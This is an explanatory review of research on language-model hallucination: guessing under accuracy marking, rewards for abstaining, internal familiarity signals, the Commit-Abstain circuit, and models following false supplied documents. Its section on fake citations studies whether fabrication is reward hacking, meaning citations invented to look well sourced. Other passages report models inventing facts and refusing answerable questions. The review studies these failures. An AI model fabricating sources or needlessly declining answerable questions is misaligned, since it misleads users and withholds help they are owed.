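The safeguard lowers ordinary accuracy for all four models, so a team that chose methods by accuracy would reject it. Under the stated schemes, every score rises. But abstaining makes no sense under the stated scheme with no penalty, so the researchers replaced the safeguard there with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The small gains under that scheme come from this prompt and don't show that abstaining no longer lowers scores.

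Stating the penalty made the models more careful, but when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have scored higher by declining every question. With a penalty of 1 point, the safeguard alone helped GPT-5 more than stating the penalty did (0.28 against 0.18), while the two worked about equally well for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

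The experiment tested what a developer would gain by adding a safeguard to a finished model. It didn't involve training a model under the new marking, so it can't show whether models learned to guess because of the old marking. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident an answer should be. The shop worker who wants a thank-you note, for example, won't specify a three-point penalty for an invented day.

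### Fake citations: inability or incentive?

A model might invent a reference because it can't recall a real one, or because its training favoured answers that look well sourced. The second would be a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, as when a model supplies many citations but few real ones. Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered his predictions and analysis plan before he queried any model.

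The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third call for well-known works, a third for real works that few people have cited, and a third for works that don't exist. Comparing the obscure works with the non-existent ones is meant to hold ability roughly constant, since a model probably can't produce a correct citation for either. The honest answers differ, however, because only the obscure works have real citations. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards fabrication, fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure works.

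He used open-weights models, which anyone can download, because their developers often publish the base model and intermediate versions as well as the finished chatbot. He tested twelve versions from three series of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 models. Each series has a base model, a version trained on example answers, one further trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. Each version answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in databases, and a judge model with web search reviewed any that the databases couldn't confirm.

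His first test measured how often models fabricated citations at each stage of training. On obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fake citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. On well-known works, each stage multiplied the odds of a fake by about 2.4. The multiplier for obscure works was only 1.09 times as large (margin of error 0.98 to 1.21), so the steeper rise he had predicted for them did not appear. The sample had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. After he added three more versions, that chance rose to 83% and the ratio between the multipliers fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to his prediction.

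That result counts against his specific prediction, but it is weaker evidence about incentives in general. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure paper can't easily distinguish it from a fictional one. A model with an incentive to cite something might therefore invent references for both, just as a model that simply lacked the information would.

Ignorance alone can't easily explain the overall rise in fabrication, since a chatbot starts out with whatever its base model knows. However, much of the rise comes from citing more often. Only 5% of the OLMo base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for its final release. Most of the increase in fabrication had also appeared by the end of training on example answers, when a model copies answers and earns no reward. The later preference stage added less, and the final stage added nothing.

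For the second test Naboulsi kept the models fixed and changed the prompt.

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The figures are estimated shares of answers with a fake citation. To check whether post-trained models invented more references only because they wrote more, another prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources. The share was then 45.5%, 28 points lower than when the prompt asked for citations. The difference was 13 points in an analysis that followed his original checking procedure. The fall among base models is less reliable. In the base model of Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three added versions, the rate rose from 48% to 72% when the prompt asked for citations.

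This was the clearest result of the study, but obedience would explain it just as well as reward hacking. A chatbot that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply two citations when asked for them, and may make them up if it can't recall any. Instructions can also discourage citations. A prompt stating that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

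The third test looked for signs of fabrication in the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model. A detector trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, while one trained on citations separated real from fake fairly well. In the fourth test, a simple scoring program learned to tell post-trained answers from base ones by surface features, such as the number of citations and whether they had plausible authors and journals. On a series it hadn't seen, it scored the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counted citations without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. The test doesn't show whether any developer used such a reward.

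The exact rates are uncertain. Naboulsi alone labelled a sample of 150 citations, and the judge model found 78% of those he had labelled as fabricated. The judge model also became more likely to label citations as fake partway through the study. Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven", and notes that a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

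### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) changed the reward, though for exam questions rather than citations. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on medical exam questions with four possible answers and an added "I don't know". They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount that they varied.

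By the earlier algebra, a guess earns $2q - 1$ on average with these rewards. If abstaining earns $r$, the model should therefore answer when $q$ is above $(1+r)/2$, because answering then earns more than abstaining. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Worth answering above | Qwen-3-4B | Granite-3.3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
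| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

As predicted, both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. At a reward of −0.5, which makes abstaining worth as much as a random pick from four options, neither model abstained. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the change from no abstentions to 41% or 100% is far too large to be chance.

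Before training, and without the option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% of answers right and 32.5% wrong. Training with the highest reward cut wrong answers to 10.3%, but correct answers also fell, to 48.0%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for errors. When the untrained model was given the option to abstain, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. If a correct answer gains one point and an error loses one, the untrained model with that option scores 38.1 points per hundred questions and the trained model scores 37.7. If an error loses three points, the trained model scores 17.1 and the untrained model scores −16.5. Some of the lost accuracy may be unrelated to abstaining, since the trained version that answered every question got only 60.6% right.

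This is more direct evidence for the incentive argument than a survey of benchmarks, because the researchers changed the reward and the amount of guessing changed with it. It shows that marking can affect how much small models guess. Researchers still don't know how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from benchmark marking.

The highest reward for abstaining led Granite to stop answering entirely. Granite had answered 46.8% of the questions correctly before training, but this reward made answering worthwhile only above 65% confidence. A model that couldn't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones would therefore get the most reward by never answering. Qwen kept some ability to choose which questions to answer, since 82% of the answers it still gave were correct. A reward can set how sure a model should be before it answers, but the model also needs some internal signal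 of how sure it is.

On open-ended competition mathematics problems, untrained Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, even when the prompt allowed it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, and after training with a reward of −0.25 the model still never abstained, although its correct answers rose from about half to 66%. Jha and colleagues then tried teaching it to abstain first, by replacing a random 30% of the answers in a set of medical training examples with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems, its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its correct ones from 46% to 35%. Replacing only the answers to questions that the model had got wrong worked less well, with 34% wrong and 21% correct. The researchers suspect that this taught the model to abstain too often, in about 60% of cases, and that the later rewards couldn't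 undo it.

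## What happens inside a model that answers without knowing?

Researchers have examined models' activations before the first word of an answer is written, looking for an internal signal that the model should abstain. They have found several such signals, but the models often answer anyway.

### When a name seems familiar

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model from *features*, which are patterns of activity that a person can often label with a concept, such as "sport" or "unknown name". They traced which features strengthened or weakened others in producing an answer, then checked their findings by changing those features in the real model.

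The researchers tested Haiku with Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. Without chat formatting, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", which is reasonable when imitating text, since such sentences end with a sport. When they asked the same thing as a chat question, Haiku apologised and declined to answer. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Other features active in chats generally switch this group on, so declining seems to be the default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

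If this account is right, a researcher should be able to create or remove an invented answer by changing the features directly.

| Haiku's task | Normal reply | Change to the features | Reply after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Name Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes a word like "Underspecified" |
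| Name Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" | Still doesn't decline |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Hallucinates |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually declines |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and Haiku credited him with a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and these suppressed the default refusal. Once Haiku had started to answer, a famous paper from his field was a plausible guess. When asked about Batson, whose name is less familiar, Haiku said it could not answer. A model can therefore be more likely to invent details about a partly familiar name than about an unfamiliar one.

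Most of the changes had the expected effect, but they had to be much larger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They report that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier found similar signals in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using many more names. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched the activations at the end of each name for directions that were active for one group and not the other. One direction was active for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song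 "Turquoise Submarine", but not for the real names.

Adding this "unknown" direction to the activations, as in the sycophancy experiments, made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added directions were about twice the size of the activations.

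The signal also affected recall. *Attention heads* move information between tokens in a model, and some of them carry facts from a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to known names too. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, but the same directions also changed refusals in the chat model. Post-training may therefore teach a model to refuse by using a familiarity signal it already had.

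But the experiment left out half-known entities, which fall between the two groups. It supports the idea that models separate known names from unknown ones, though the explanation of Karpathy's wrong paper still depends mainly on that one example.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports a very wide gap between familiarity and knowledge in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka tested the models on famous, obscure and invented names. He trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate famous names from invented ones before the model answered. He evaluated it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen famous name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probe reached at least 0.99 for every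 model.

Even so, the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest did so for 19. More lenient marking raised these counts to 6 and 33. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Across 2,520 answers, a third of them about athletes who don't exist, the models refused twice and hedged once.

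These models recognised names but had almost no tendency to decline, so the default refusal in Haiku isn't a general property of language models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar divide when it tested models on named people. One group often answered "unknown", while another always produced a confident biography.

Fame alone is also a poor guide to errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists and measured the scientists' fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. Every model hallucinated less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. In one setting, a Claude model hallucinated in 17% of those cases and 34% of the others. A model may know enough about a famous scientist to rule them out. This result rules out a simple pull towards famous names, but it doesn't refute the account of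 Karpathy's paper, where the model had to supply a fact about one person instead of choosing between two.

A developer could still make a chatbot decline to answer whenever a name seemed unfamiliar. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that such a chatbot would decline more often when asked about lesser-known people and places, including ones it could describe correctly.

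### Measuring the choice to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that influence whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Half the questions from each dataset had no supported answer. In KUQ, these questions concern topics such as unsolved problems and future events. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and in MuSiQue, they require several documents, one of which is missing.

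The first step was to measure a model's preference before it writes anything. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, including "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". They treated every other token as the start of an answer. A model gives each possible next token a score, its *logit*, which determines the token's probability. The *commit-abstain margin* for a question $x$ is

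$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where $z_{c^*}$ is the highest score of any answering token and $z_{a^*}$ is the highest score of any abstaining token. A positive margin means that the model prefers to answer. With a margin of 3, the best answering token is about 20 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases.

The margin had a mean AUROC of 0.811, which means that if you pick an answerable and an unanswerable question at random, the answerable one will have the higher margin about 81% of the time. The models therefore responded differently to the two kinds of question, but on 27% of the unanswerable ones the margin still favoured answering. That figure ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

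The second step was to split the margin between the model's components. Each layer of a model contains attention heads and an *MLP sublayer*, which processes the information at each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the logits come from the final total. If the last rescaling step is held fixed, the margin is a sum:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

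Here $v_k(x)$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa(x)$ is what the components don't contribute. A positive contribution favours answering. In one case, a Llama model had a margin of 7.94 on an unanswerable question. A single MLP sublayer contributed 8.27, and the rest added up to about −0.33.

A component can contribute a lot without helping to distinguish the two kinds of question, since it might push towards answering every time. The third step therefore used *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale a component's output. For each model, the researchers put gates on 72 to 87 promising components and adjusted the gates automatically to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the adjustment twice, first with added pressure to open every gate and then with added pressure to close every gate.

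Most gates on irrelevant components follow the pressure. The researchers called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. They kept only components that got the same label in at least eight of ten runs with different random starts. These components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP sublayers.

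### Early commitment and late correction

On unanswerable questions, the contributions at first built up in favour of answering, even when the model eventually abstained. The total dropped sharply about 80% of the way through the layers if the model abstained, but if it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% before falling. Components that promoted answering also tended to come earlier than those that promoted abstaining. By 70% of the way through, they outnumbered them by an average of 2.5 to 1, though only 1.2 to 1 in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer without support because the later components correct too little.

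To test this, they amplified each kind of component. Multiplying the abstention-promoting outputs by up to three reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had opposite effects of similar size. At a factor of 1,000, the commitment-promoting components eliminated nearly all needless abstentions, but the abstention-promoting ones still left many unsupported answers. The researchers see this as evidence that the corrective signal is inherently weaker. But at that strength one component's output overwhelms everything else in the model, so the result may be weak evidence about normal operation.

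Removing the commitment-promoting components made the model answer more often. It switched 31.7% of all questions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. If these components simply built up commitment, removing them should have made the model abstain more.

Part of the problem is how the components are labelled. The gating compares a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions but ignores whether they are positive or negative. A component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is labelled "abstention-promoting", although it pushes towards answering in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that the commitment-promoting components help the model to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

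A correction that is too weak can't explain all the models' mistakes, because they also leaned towards abstaining on some questions they could have answered. Averaged over the study's results, the margin wrongly favoured abstaining on 29% of answerable questions, slightly more often than it wrongly favoured answering on unanswerable ones. Qwen 3.5 9B, which gave the fewest unsupported answers, would have declined 45% of the questions it could have answered.

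### A better judge of when to answer

The margin adds all the contributions into one number, which can hide a useful pattern among them. The researchers trained a small neural network to use the circuit's separate contributions to predict whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. The same kind of network trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin. On two datasets not used in its training, the circuit-based network beat the margin by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

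The gain came mostly from answering more questions. The figures below are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Nguyen and colleagues report, averaged over the ten models. Each cell shows the rate for the margin first and the added classifier second.

| Dataset | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% / 8% | 24% / 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% / 39% | 25% / 12% |
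| MuSiQue | 12% / 26% | 47% / 19% |
| All three | 30% / 25% | 32% / 13% |

On KUQ, the classifier greatly reduced both errors. On MuSiQue, it led to far fewer needless abstentions but more than doubled the rate of unsupported answers. A developer could set a stricter threshold to reduce invented answers, but the model would then abstain more often. HaMI, an existing detector that reads activations from the model's reply, was 79.2% accurate on the same questions, which means much of the improvement doesn't require locating a circuit.

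All the models were small enough for the researchers to inspect. They repeated the classifier test on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters and found similar gains. Applying the method to a commercial chatbot requires access to its activations.

Using the first token to tell whether a model will answer or say "I don't know" works better for short questions than for ordinary writing. The shop worker's thank-you note begins with "Tom" whether or not the chatbot later invents the detail about Saturday, and a request for a note gives it no obvious reason to begin with "I don't know". We therefore can't use the margin at the start of the note to predict whether the model will make up a day.

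The datasets also label every question as answerable or not, which is difficult. The question with a margin of 7.94 was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The model answered that data sharing and patient engagement could. KUQ labels the question unanswerable, but the reply is a vague opinion with no obviously invented details.

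The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions either. Haiku was asked to name a paper by Karpathy, who has written some, so its mistake would fall outside the study. The familiar-name account and the Commit-Abstain Circuit mostly explain different failures.

### Does the model know that it doesn't know?

Nguyen and colleagues reason that if the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the activations behind it must contain information about answerability. That is correct, but the model computes its activations from the prompt, so the prompt must contain at least as much of that information. For example, a reader can tell that a question about the winner of a future election has no answer yet, and a probe might succeed by detecting the same clue. The activations can therefore carry information about answerability without the model knowing whether the question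 is answerable.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) found that probes of a web agent's activations could predict whether its next action would be hallucinated before the agent began writing it. The activations might contain a commitment to that action, as the researchers suggest, or they might only reflect that the agent was on a page where it tends to fail.

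Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes of the model's activations with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. On his 784 questions, the probe was 7.4 percentage points better at telling refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B, and 16.3 points better in Gemma 2 2B. The activations therefore helped predict whether the model would refuse, beyond what the question features could. In predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the probe was only 2.4 points better, which is within the noise.

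Qwen's refusals also had little to do with its knowledge. All 147 were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It never refused a question about an obscure older fact, though it got about two-thirds of those wrong. The year in the question seems to have triggered the refusals.

Changing a model's activations gives better evidence than reading them, because it can show that a signal affects the answer. By changing them, Kazei made Qwen begin every reply like a refusal, but only about a third of those replies went on to refuse. Forcing the same opening words without touching the activations worked equally well. So the 97.6% match between first tokens and full replies in the Commit-Abstain study may not hold when someone interferes with the model. Pushing the activations the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers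 but left correct answers intact, so the change affected whether Qwen declined to answer, not what it could recall.

The experiments support the claim that some models carry a signal of familiarity that influences whether they refuse to answer. The claim that a model knows its answer is wrong is much stronger. Versions of the abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?* differ in how strongly they describe the same results. In one version, the findings suggest that models "might have self-knowledge", while in the version on the conference website, they show that models can have it.

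The stronger claim is most plausible for Llama 3.2 3B. On two sets of general knowledge questions, Kazei's probe was 21 to 25 points better than the question alone at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, and it kept most of that advantage on a different dataset. Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it had previously answered confidently but wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. That training may have strengthened the signal, but the three models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish this.

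## Why do models misreport texts they were given, or describe texts they never received?

Chatbots get questions about supplied documents wrong, and they sometimes describe documents they never received. A question about a supplied document should be easier than one about someone's birthday, because the chatbot can find the answer in its context instead of having to recall it from training.

This made-up example helps distinguish four failures. A museum notice states that the Louvre will close on Wednesdays this May, that groups must book by phone and that other visitors can book online. A user asks a chatbot to summarise the notice.

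| Failure | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|
| Parametric knowledge overrides the text | "The museum closes on Tuesdays," which is its usual closing day |
| The model misses or misreads a passage | "All visitors must book by phone." |
| The model adds an unsupported detail | "The museum will close on Wednesdays for building work." |
| The model describes something that never existed | A summary of the notice, although the upload failed |

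The cause of a wrong answer isn't always clear from the answer. If the notice had also mentioned the usual closing day, the model could have got "Tuesdays" from its training or from the wrong line of the notice.

### When a document contradicts the model's training

To find out whether a model answers from a passage or from its training, researchers alter a fact in the passage and ask about it. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) does this with facts that the model gets right without any passage, such as the location of a famous landmark. An answer that gives the edited location counts as coming from the passage, and one that gives the original location counts as coming from training. The study also uses pairs of passages that differ in a single invented name or date. If the answer changes along with the passage, the model must be using the passage. The study tests a system that stores passages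 as additions to a model's weights, but the same scoring works for passages in a prompt.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a simple version with five models and 450 questions, many of them about who directed or wrote something. The "document" was one confident sentence containing a wrong answer. In one condition, the sentence came just before the question. In another, the model answered the question first, then was given the sentence in the next message and asked again. In a smaller test with 100 of the questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer.

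| Model | Document alone | After its own answer, obscure subject | After its own answer, well-known subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

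When given only the document, four of the five models almost always gave the document's answer. GPT-5.5 got 62% of the questions right without a document, so ignorance doesn't explain this. When a single message reminded GPT-5.5 of its own answer and then presented the false sentence, it switched in 98% of cases, whether its own answer had been right or wrong.

The models resisted more after answering for themselves, especially on subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the model having committed itself in an earlier turn. But the follow-up message also began with "New source disagrees", a warning that the other prompts lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the earlier answer.

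The instruction about which source to use made the largest difference. All five models gave the document's false answer almost every time when told to answer only from the document. The three closed commercial models mostly ignored the document when told to use their own knowledge, but that instruction worked much less well for DeepSeek and Llama. It therefore helps to tell a model which source to use, though this is less reliable with some models.

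Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found much more interference between the two sources. They first asked each model the same question in several wordings to find its consistent answers. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. In their example, a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder from an asteroid impact. The plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity, and the absurd one to a dance party.

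When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its own knowledge. When told to use only its own knowledge, it was 89.2% accurate with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted what it knew. The model therefore disregarded some passages it was told to use, and relied on many despite being told not to. Changing the strength of the instruction changed the models' scores but not the pattern.

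The studies used different versions of GPT, which may explain some of the disagreement. The tasks also differed. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from one sentence, while the other study's models had to write an explanation and then choose among four options. Writing an explanation gives a model more opportunity to use what it learned in training.

Plausibility may also explain why two older experiments disagree. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2021 study in which models ignored altered passages about 47% of the time, and a later one in which they followed contradictory passages about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped one name for another and left the rest of the passage describing the original person or thing. The later study used fluently written passages with no such mismatch. This explanation fits the results, but Jeripity Venkata's own experiment didn't vary the quality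 of the passage.

Copying an altered fact is also easier than reasoning from it. Suppose a user asks which river would be nearest to the Eiffel Tower if the tower stood in Rome. The model has to combine the false location with the knowledge of Rome stored in its parameters. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested models on problems of this kind and found that they often used only their stored knowledge. Simple further training often damaged that knowledge without reliably teaching the models to combine it with altered facts.

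Judge models have the same difficulty. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the passage provided recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". A model answered that you usually can, and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o only had to check whether this matched the reference answer, but it marked the reply wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the graders agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

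### Giving the document's words a bonus

Developers can also push a model towards a document while it writes. Context-Fidelity Boosting (CFB), which Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a bonus to the logit of every token that occurs in the supplied text:

$$\tilde{l}_t(w) = l_t(w) + \Delta_t(w) \quad \text{for } w \in V_S$$

Here $l_t(w)$ is the model's ordinary score for token $w$ at step $t$, $\Delta_t(w)$ is the bonus and $V_S$ is the set of tokens in the text. All other tokens keep their ordinary scores.

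A bonus of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of a token in the text, relative to any token outside it, by $e^{\Delta}$. Suppose a passage names Paris as the host of the Olympics, but the model gives "Tokyo" 20 times the probability of "Paris". A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of "Paris" by about 7.4, which still leaves "Tokyo" 2.7 times as probable. With a bonus of 3, the two are about equally probable. Very large bonuses made summaries worse in the researchers' tests, so a developer can't just keep raising the bonus until the model always follows the text.

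The simplest version of CFB gives every token in the text the same bonus. A "context-aware" version adjusts its size to the example:

$$\Delta = \delta_{\min} + (\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min})\,D$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities with the passage differ from those without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A "token-aware" version then shares this bonus out unevenly. It favours tokens that receive more of the model's attention and those closer in meaning to the rest of the passage.

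The adjustment shrinks the bonus when it is most needed. A model that ignores the passage makes similar predictions with and without it, so $D$ is small. In the tests with contradictory passages, the context-aware version was no more accurate than the fixed bonus.

Zhang and colleagues compared CFB with three earlier decoding methods on three fairly old open models. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the best earlier method, then that of token-aware CFB.

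| Model | Passage agrees with training | Passage contradicts training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% / 60.1% | 73.8% / 35.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 47.9% / 64.0% | 74.2% / 11.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 66.8% / 73.4% | 86.5% / 32.4% |

CFB helped when the two sources agreed, but did badly when they conflicted. The other versions of CFB also stayed below 37% with contradictory passages. ADACAD did best on these passages because it works against the model's own preferences as well as strengthening the passage's influence. CFB raises the score for "Paris" without lowering the score for "Tokyo", so a model that prefers "Tokyo" strongly enough will still choose it. These comparisons don't include the same models with ordinary decoding, so they can't show how much CFB improves on it.

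The scores also don't show the harm of following a false document. In the contradiction test, the "correct" answer is the altered one, so ADACAD's 86.5% is the rate at which Llama3-8B repeated something the researchers had made false. An editor checking a document would want this, but it would mislead a user who wanted the truth. CFB gives the same bonus to a document's words whether they are true or false, and the researchers didn't measure how many true answers it turns false. A false passage can do a lot of damage even without a bonus. GPT-5.2's score fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible contradiction was present.

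### Missing or misreading a passage

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows that a misreading can look like a knowledge conflict. According to the passage in the example, a 2012 survey measured the Great Wall of China at 21,196 kilometres, compared with an earlier estimate of 8,850 kilometres. The model was asked for the length according to the survey and how it compared with previous estimates. With ordinary decoding, it answered 8,850 kilometres. The researchers present this as the model relying on its training, but the passage also contains that number, so the model may have read the passage and picked the wrong figure.

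Another decoding method gave the length as "13,171 miles (8,850 kilometers)". This combines the passage's new measurement in miles with its old one in kilometres, as if they were equal.

CFB produced the right answer in this example, but its fixed bonus can't have helped the model choose between the figures. Both occur in the passage, so they get the same bonus and their relative probabilities don't change. The mistake would also pass a check that only looked for the answer's words in the source, as "column D" did in the thank-you note.

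A model can also use one passage correctly and leave out another. Sun and colleagues gave models two passages that contradicted each other, and expected them to report both answers and explain the disagreement. On a measure that penalises both missing and wrong answers, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was absurd. A reader who gets only one answer may not realise that the sources disagree.

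When Sun and colleagues repeated a contradictory passage several times, models did better on questions that they were supposed to answer from it. Repetition helped about as much as, or more than, adding an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model. In tasks that called for both answers, however, the remaining mistakes tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often, so repeating one source can also make a model more likely to leave out another.

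These experiments tested whether models would accept or combine information, not whether they could find it in a long document. Jeripity Venkata's documents were one sentence long, and neither study varied the position of the relevant sentence within a long text. Their results therefore don't show how often a chatbot would miss a clause on page 40 of a contract.

### Adding a detail to an accurate summary

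The "building work" in the museum example doesn't contradict the notice, which gives no reason for the closure. Museums often close for building work, so without a stated reason, the phrase is a likely continuation after "will close on Wednesdays for". A model can add such a detail even if it has used every sentence of the notice correctly.

Favouring the source's words should make these additions less likely, and Zhang and colleagues report some evidence that it does. They sampled 200 examples, half from a set of news articles to summarise and half from the test with altered facts. By GPT-4o's count, token-aware CFB averaged 0.67 hallucinations per output, compared with 0.95 for ADACAD and 1.24 for CAD, an older method. Three human experts rated faithfulness from 1 to 5 and ranked the methods in the same order, with averages of 4.31, 4.03 and 3.82.

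CFB's higher rating for faithfulness is surprising because half of these examples came from the test in which it had been far less accurate than ADACAD. The published ratings combine the two halves, so readers can't tell whether CFB did especially well on summaries or whether the raters and the accuracy score measured different things. The hallucination count is also an average over all kinds of unsupported claims, including contradictions, and doesn't isolate the harmless-looking additions that a reader is most likely to miss.

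CFB needs access to a model's logits, so it suits developers who run their own models. Users of a commercial chatbot can instead tell it not to add anything.

### Describing an image that isn't there

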